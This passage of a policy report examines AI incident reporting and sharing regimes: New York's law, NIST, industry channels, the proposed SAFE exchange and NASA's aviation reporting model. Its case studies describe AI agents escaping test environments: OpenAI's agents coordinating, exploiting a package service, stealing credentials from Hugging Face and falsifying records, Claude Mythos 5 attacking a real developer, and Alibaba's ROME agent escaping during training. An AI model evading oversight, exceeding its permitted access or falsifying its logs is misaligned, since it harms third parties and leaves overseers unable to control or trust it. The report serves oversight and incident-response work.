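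Reporting is more complicated when an outside organisation runs the test, as AISI did with Claude Mythos 5. New York's duty covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's models, so the developer would have to report even if the tester held all the records. Testers and developers should probably agree beforehand on how quickly the tester will share those records.

### NIST's two workstreams

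The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how organisations should respond to AI incidents, whether or not they have to report them. The White House gave NIST this task in the AI Action Plan. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented two planned workstreams in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026.

The first will update existing cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI, such as model theft, tampering with training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The second will recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunction, particularly when they threaten national security or public safety. Its examples range from criminals using a model to help make a bioweapon to agents exploiting loopholes in their tasks.

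Under the working definitions, whether a near miss counts as an incident depends on the cause. An attack on AI counts if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system or its data, but misuse or a malfunction counts only if it caused harm. If a check blocks a mistaken payment by the refund agent, the event could count if an attacker tricked the agent, but not if the agent made the mistake on its own. The escaped agent's case would count only if reading the files was itself harmful. These were early definitions for discussion, so NIST may still change them.

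Raunak and Cihon also asked whether NIST's general guidance on incident response was already sufficient. OpenAI's experience in July suggests it may not be, because repairs that would have suited an ordinary intrusion didn't stop the agents from getting out again. Guidance on malfunctions should probably tell responders to pause the agents and read their transcripts before restoring the service.

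### Evidence for mandatory reports

The best evidence on mandatory incident reporting comes from older industries. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari that found consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% in states that required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the attorney general. The requirement may have made companies more careful, since a breach was harder to hide. Mandatory reports can also give regulators much of their information. By one estimate, device manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database.

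Neither result shows that reporting would make AI agents safer. People can usually recognise a stolen identity or a broken medical device, but an agent's failure may look like a successful run. Reports could still help with failures that several companies share. If three developers each report an agent that escaped through the same kind of package service, a regulator can warn other developers. Competing developers may be reluctant to share such details unless they are required to.

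### Burden, vague thresholds and liability

Businesses have objected most visibly to the burden of reporting. According to Mascellino, many comments on the CIRCIA proposal asked for a narrower scope, less work and closer alignment with other federal rules. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that CISA then held town halls on the rule's "scope and burden". CISA had already missed a legal deadline in October 2025, and later missed its own target of May 2026.

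Requiring reports of near misses would add much more work. At the highest healthcare estimate, a developer with five harmful incidents a year would have 1,500 near misses to report. A regulator could struggle to read them all, just as analysts struggle with too many alerts. A reasonable compromise is to require reports of severe harm and of a few clearly defined near misses, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission. Reporting other near misses could stay voluntary. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that companies shouldn't be punished for reporting their own near misses.

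Overlapping rules add to the burden because one event could require reports to several governments with different deadlines. New York can partly avoid this by accepting an equivalent federal report if the developer sends the state a copy at the same time.

Vague thresholds can make a reporting duty easy to evade. When US rules didn't clearly define which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or gave misleading answers. Exemptions can have a similar effect. Some state laws excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. California and New York's exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" could become a similar loophole if developers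 describe their tests broadly.

Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. New York exempts reports from public-records requests and gives private parties no new right to sue under the Act. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) adds that a company can state which parts of an incident were outside its control. But the office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety rules, and an honest report could reveal such a violation. New York could encourage candid reports by promising not to fine a company on the basis of its report alone, while keeping the penalty for failing to report.

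The reporting deadlines start only when a company knows or believes that an incident has happened, so a company with poor monitoring will learn of fewer incidents and report fewer. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. New York's Act has no similar requirement to monitor agents, although large developers must publish how they identify critical safety incidents and follow what they publish.

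New York's reporting form also requires little technical detail. Developers must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether they were using the model internally. From this, the state can learn that an agent failed, but not where the failure began. The office can make rules that require more information after an incident, and could use them to ask developers to preserve the transcripts, the tool calls with their arguments, and a list of any gaps in the record.

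## How companies share incident findings

A government that receives an incident report may not pass the details on to other companies with similar agents. New York, for example, plans to give its lawmakers only anonymised totals each year. When one developer's agents escape through a package service, other developers need to know quickly and in enough detail to check their own systems. Companies have several ways to exchange findings, but most cover software flaws and outside attackers rather than the behaviour of a company's own agents.

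### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a May brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of what companies, researchers and governments learn, and it doesn't depend on a particular event. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is containing an incident and repairing the damage, often under time pressure and with incomplete information.

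After the Hugging Face intrusion, different groups needed different information. To contain the damage, Hugging Face had to know exactly which credentials the agents had taken. A regulator would have wanted to know what happened and who was responsible. Other developers mainly needed to know how the agents had escaped, which OpenAI could have explained without revealing any credentials.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends voluntary channels for most near misses. It argues that broad reporting duties would bury serious reports among minor ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duties narrow. But the Forum also makes a fair point that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. New York's reporting deadline starts when a developer learns facts that suggest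 a critical incident, and a dated message to other companies could later show when it learned them.

### The existing channels

In March 2025, the Forum's members agreed to share information on flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, including hacking and autonomy. They may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing models and preparing for incidents. The agreement would probably cover an escape like OpenAI's. But Hugging Face isn't one of the six companies taking part, so a warning sent only through the Forum would not have reached it.

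MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, started a service called AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. It collects reports of attacks on AI systems and anonymizes them before passing them on. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook explains which details of an AI-related attack or flaw companies should send to CISA, and how CISA will handle them.

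Volunteers and researchers have built the public AI Incident Database mostly from news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that collects news reports automatically.

| Channel | Who can submit | Who can read | What is known of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | The same six companies | The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no figures |
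| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | Members that MITRE approves | MITRE doesn't seem to publish the number of reports |
| CISA's playbook | Companies and other organisations, voluntarily | CISA, and partners within limits set by the sender | CISA doesn't seem to publish figures for AI incidents |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, subject to an editor's review | Everyone | More than 1,000 incidents by the end of 2025 |

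Public databases show what kinds of harm have occurred, but news stories rarely contain enough information to find the step where an agent failed. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that existing reporting processes are insufficient for understanding agent incidents. They call for structured information, such as the user's prompts, that could help reveal the cause.

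An incident can also stay out of the news for a long time. In a comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, Justin Flores describes an agent called ROME that escaped during training at Alibaba. A cloud firewall detected the activity, which staff first took for an ordinary security incident. They identified their own agent as the source only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training traces. According to Flores, the company mentioned the escape as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the media didn't notice for months.

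Longpre and Appel (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that outside researchers who find flaws lack legal protection and have no common system for distributing their findings. Many therefore report nothing, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form and a coordination centre that would send each report to every affected company. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system with a working demonstration. Such a system could spread warnings about known weaknesses, but outsiders usually can't supply the private records of an agent's run.

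### The missing US centre

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, energy companies and other industries already have such centres, where members warn each other about attacks. The AI centre had apparently not opened by early December 2026.

The US government has started a narrower information-sharing effort. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that the group would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information about vulnerabilities. Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes its purpose as using AI to find and patch vulnerabilities. A flaw in a package service would fit this purpose, but an account of how agents coordinated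 their escape, or why staff let a suspicious run continue, might not.

CISA's role is also uncertain. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported in November that the administration's new AI task force did not include CISA. Experts warned that this could make it harder for the task force to work with operators of critical infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), the task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. The government was therefore still looking for ways to get these reports more than a year after calling for the new centre.

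### What SAFE would collect

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the most detailed proposal for sharing what goes wrong with agents. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented it on 4 August and invited public comments.

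Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of event that members would have to report:

- An AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without permission.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report an event even if the agent meant no harm or believed it was in a simulation, so Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software developer would count. But AISI, which ran that test, is a government body. The draft invites governments to join as "non-controlling observers", and it's unclear whether observers would have the same duty to report as companies.

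These rules would leave out many of the failures that agents cause in everyday work. An agent that refunds the wrong order uses its own company's payment tool, with permission, and may reveal nothing confidential. In *SAFE Explained*, Brandon James Allen of the security company Mitiga argues that SAFE should cover more than harm to third parties, because most AI activity takes place inside a company's own systems. Allen adds that an AI's failure to act can also be an incident. A broader rule would collect more useful lessons, but also many more reports. SAFE could start with the narrow list and let companies volunteer reports of internal failures.

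After an incident, members would have to preserve evidence. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) gives a list that includes:

- prompts, traces, tool calls and logs
- configurations and the versions of the model and its safeguards
- third-party dependencies
- identities, credentials and approvals
- a complete timeline of the incident

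A trace with default fields contains far less than this. The approvals would help show what tool calls alone can't, such as who allowed a refund or let a test continue. OpenAI would have found the timeline hardest to provide, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions.

Investigators may need the exact values of credentials to match evidence from two companies, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, but a folder of working passwords is an obvious target. A company should revoke the credentials first, keep the originals under tight control and send SAFE only what it needs.

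In an interview with Axios, NVIDIA executive Justin Boitano compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can observe everything the agent does. The comparison overstates the reliability of some harnesses, which may shorten tool results or leave records that an agent can falsify, as OpenAI's agents did.

The evidence list also favours companies that already keep good records. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) warns that a standard for evidence can cause institutions to miss events that lack that evidence. A company that stores only timings may never discover a reportable incident, and would have little to send if it did. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, suggests that companies ask how much of the evidence on SAFE's list they could produce if an agent had gone rogue yesterday.

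### Reviewing more than the model

SAFE's reviews would cover the model and everything around it, which the Linux Foundation lists as safeguards, tools, runtime environments, monitoring, human operations and outside suppliers. A review of the model alone after the July intrusion would have found agents that kept trying to pass impossible tasks. A wider review would also have found that OpenAI had switched some safeguards off, that the agents could get out through the package service, that reasoning monitors mostly didn't cover research tests, and that staff had let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI could fix several of these problems without changing the model.

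The draft gives examples of measures SAFE might recommend after an agent reaches a real system by mistake, such as blocking all outgoing connections by default, listing the permitted targets, checking the isolation independently, and stopping an agent automatically when it's unclear what the agent is allowed to do. A list of permitted targets would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because they were supposed to use the package service they exploited. An independent check of the isolation might have found the route they used. AISI already applies the first measure in its hacking tests, where agents have no internet access by default.

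SAFE could also publish reusable tests and detection rules. Other companies could then run a test for the same escape route instead of writing their own from a description. Detection rules would be harder to reuse than the tests, because they work only if companies record the same facts under compatible names.

### Deadlines for different readers

The deadlines give companies time to investigate before they have to explain a cause. Cybersecurity Dive and Axios report these:

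| Deadline | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

This sequence answers one of the Forum's concerns, that an early deadline can lead to an unreliable report if it requires a company to explain the cause before finding it. Ninety days seems enough for a serious investigation. AISI published its detailed analysis of the Mythos 5 incident, including new experiments, 87 days after noticing the unusual data transfers. A smaller company might need outside help to work as quickly.

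The thirty-day report is less certain to appear because, according to Cybersecurity Dive, publication is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company may have a good reason to wait, such as a flaw that other companies haven't fixed. But almost any company that expects a lawsuit could also cite a "legal" constraint. SAFE could reduce this problem by requiring companies to state why they are withholding a report and when they will reconsider.

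### The July intrusion under the draft

SAFE did not exist in July, and even if it had, OpenAI might not have had to follow it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when the draft appeared, and neither had joined by September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* (2026). Hugging Face, however, helped write the draft.

If OpenAI had been a member and the deadlines had run from 20 July, when the two companies connected their evidence, its confidential report to SAFE would have been due on 24 July, its public report on 19 August and its update on repairs on 18 October. Flores dates OpenAI's first public disclosure to 21 July, three days before the confidential report would have been due. By this timeline, SAFE's main benefit would have been better evidence and a wider review rather than an earlier warning.

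The 72-hour deadline would have mattered more to Hugging Face, which had customers to notify, including OpenAI.

The result changes considerably depending on when the deadline starts. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive both give the length of the main deadlines, but neither explains whether the four business days start from the event, its discovery or its confirmation. The table applies the same deadlines to earlier signals, assuming that each one would have counted as an incident or a near miss.

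| If the clock had started on | Because | Confidential report due | Public report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team noticed the agents' message board and forbidden internet access | 1 June | 25 June |
| 27 June | Staff traced a port sweep to OpenAI's agents | 2 July | 27 July |
| 5 July | Staff found an intruder in the package service | 9 July | 4 August |
| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face began | 16 July | 10 August |
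| 20 July | The companies connected their evidence | 24 July | 19 August |

In the first three cases, any confidential report would have been due before the intrusion, but it isn't clear that the draft would have required one. On 27 June, the agents were moving through OpenAI's own network and, as far as the staff knew, hadn't yet entered another organisation's system. The draft disregards what the agent believed, but its rule about continued probing applies only once the operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised, and the staff seem to have regarded it as part of a hacking test.

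A report on 2 July wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack either. SAFE would have had nine days to read it, recognise the danger and persuade someone to act. The public version wouldn't have been due until two weeks after the intrusion. The report might have been most useful inside OpenAI, because somebody would have had to describe the event in writing and explain to senior staff why the run was still going.

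To make this more likely, the time limit for reporting could start when a company learns certain facts, even if it hasn't understood them. One such fact could be that an agent has used a route out of its test environment that nobody gave it. OpenAI's staff knew this on 27 June, so the rule would have applied even though they didn't recognise an attack. The rule would produce some unnecessary reports, so the first notice should be short.

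Even a perfect reporting deadline wouldn't stop an attack in progress, because agents can read hundreds of secrets within hours, as they did on 19 July. Only monitoring and an immediate response are fast enough. SAFE's reports are more likely to help the next company that is attacked.

### How NASA gets pilots to report

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Since the 1970s, ASRS has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and unsafe situations. Mitiga puts the total at roughly two million reports.

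In CircleID, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes filing an incident report after mistaking an order to stay out of the controlled airspace around a busy airport for permission to enter. Another radio call had interrupted the instruction from air traffic control. The mistake caused no harm, but it could have been dangerous on a busier day.

Several features made it reasonable to admit the mistake. The report went to NASA, which can't punish pilots, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes names before it adds a report to the database, and returns the part of the form that identifies the sender as proof of filing. FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* adds that a report filed within ten days can earn a waiver of certain disciplinary actions. TinyFish notes that this protection excludes crimes, accidents, deliberate violations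 and repeat offenders.

| Feature | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Mostly organisations |
| Who receives the report | A public body that can't punish the reporter | An exchange that members of the alliance would set up |
| Identity | NASA removes it and doesn't keep it | Removal is a principle, without a working system yet |
| Reward for reporting | Limited protection from penalties | No legal protection |
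| Access to lessons | Anyone can search the reports and read the bulletins | Some findings and recommendations published |

The first difference is that a pilot can report a problem without asking the airline, while the company engineer who knows most about a near miss might need approval from managers and lawyers before sending anything to SAFE. A separate reporting channel for employees would bring in events that their companies prefer to keep quiet, but the engineer might then have to choose between reporting and honoring a confidentiality agreement.

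Anonymity would also be harder. Many pilots might have misheard the instruction that Accascina did, but few companies could have hundreds of agents running an unreleased research model. Anyone in the industry could probably guess which company such a report came from. SAFE could remove the details that make an incident recognisable, but other companies may need those details. It could instead wait until it has several similar incidents and publish what they have in common.

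The comparison with a flight recorder mixes two aviation systems. ASRS relies on written accounts from people. After a crash, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines the flight recorder and can legally compel evidence. SAFE tries to do both jobs with voluntary members. If AI companies followed aviation's example, the port sweep on 27 June could be reported to a confidential exchange, while an intrusion into another company would go to investigators who could demand the records.

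Accascina mainly objects to who would control the system. Companies would run SAFE and governments could only observe, whereas NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in the result. The Linux Foundation says the draft does call for independent governance and recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control the findings. The alliance's move to the foundation on 2 September helps because NVIDIA no longer runs it alone, but the foundation is an industry association, not a public regulator or research agency. Accascina suggests giving public institutions, such as the OECD, a role in defining incidents and distributing the lessons, but no veto or access to confidential reports.

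Accascina also proposes that reports stay confidential while lessons become public by default. Exceptions would be narrow, documented and temporary, and the company involved could not make the final decision on them alone. Making lessons public by default seems right for agent failures, because anyone can run an open model and many who do will never join the alliance.

### Why a company would report its own failure

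SAFE has no safe harbour, a legal rule that protects people who follow a set procedure. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." A company could therefore keep detailed records for SAFE and later have to give them to someone who sues it.

SAFE would add more of this risk for near misses than for serious incidents. After a serious incident in the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence anyway, so SAFE would add less risk than it may seem. Without SAFE, a company might delete records of a near miss on its usual schedule, and nobody outside would know what they had contained. Other companies could also learn from near misses before anyone is harmed.

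The draft's supporters expect companies to take part anyway because security teams already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Six competing developers have exchanged information through the Frontier Model Forum for more than a year under a contract, which offers some support for this view. The contract limits how they can use the information, which may make sharing easier, but it can't stop a court or regulator from asking for the same records.

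Security teams' existing habit of sharing information may not carry over to SAFE. They usually share details about an attacker, such as an address or a piece of malicious code. SAFE would also ask for evidence of a company's own mistakes, including its prompts, permissions and decisions. It is much easier for a company to report an attack from an outside address than to admit that its own agent attacked somebody and that it let the attack continue.

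The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also supports the existing habit of sharing by protecting US companies from some lawsuits when they share cyber threat information under its rules. That protection might cover a description of how an agent got past a security control, but probably not everything on SAFE's evidence list. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that the law was close to expiring. If Congress lets it lapse, the sharing culture that SAFE's supporters rely on may weaken.

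Even companies that trust each other can be tempted to let others do the reporting. A member benefits from every report that other members file, but takes on legal and reputational risk when it files its own. SAFE could reserve its most detailed findings for members that file reports, although that would conflict with making lessons public. Large customers could provide a better incentive by buying agents only from suppliers that take part.

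Parnes argues that SAFE can work only as a system for learning, and that mandatory disclosure rules encourage companies to reveal as little as possible. Parnes's example is the US securities regulator's rule that gives listed companies four business days to disclose a serious cyber incident. SAFE also allows four business days for the first report to the exchange, but that report is confidential, so engineers may write more freely. They may lose that freedom if lawyers have to edit each report in case it appears in court.

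Flores raises a harder problem: AI companies have less reason than pilots to report their mistakes. Air traffic controllers can often see a pilot's mistake on radar, so the pilot has good reason to report it before someone else does. Outsiders usually can't observe an AI company's agents, so the company may reasonably expect a near miss to stay secret. Accascina replies that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. That would help, but it wouldn't give a reluctant company a reason to use it.

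Offering protection is therefore more important for agents than for aircraft. Flores doubts that lawmakers would grant immunity to AI companies after the escapes of 2026, and broad immunity would be hard to justify. Congress could copy the limits of the aviation system instead. It could protect only near misses that a company reports within ten days, and exclude deliberate violations, repeated failures and events that harm others. It could also keep the report out of court while leaving the original logs available to anyone with a legal right to them.

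SAFE is not yet in effect. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a current request for comments, and Mitiga's page still described it as a proposed framework in late November. There is no sign that the alliance has adopted a final version or begun to accept reports. Until it does, the developer of an escaped agent can warn the affected company, share the incident through the Forum if it is a member, or publish its own account, but it can't get legal protection from SAFE for reporting a near miss.
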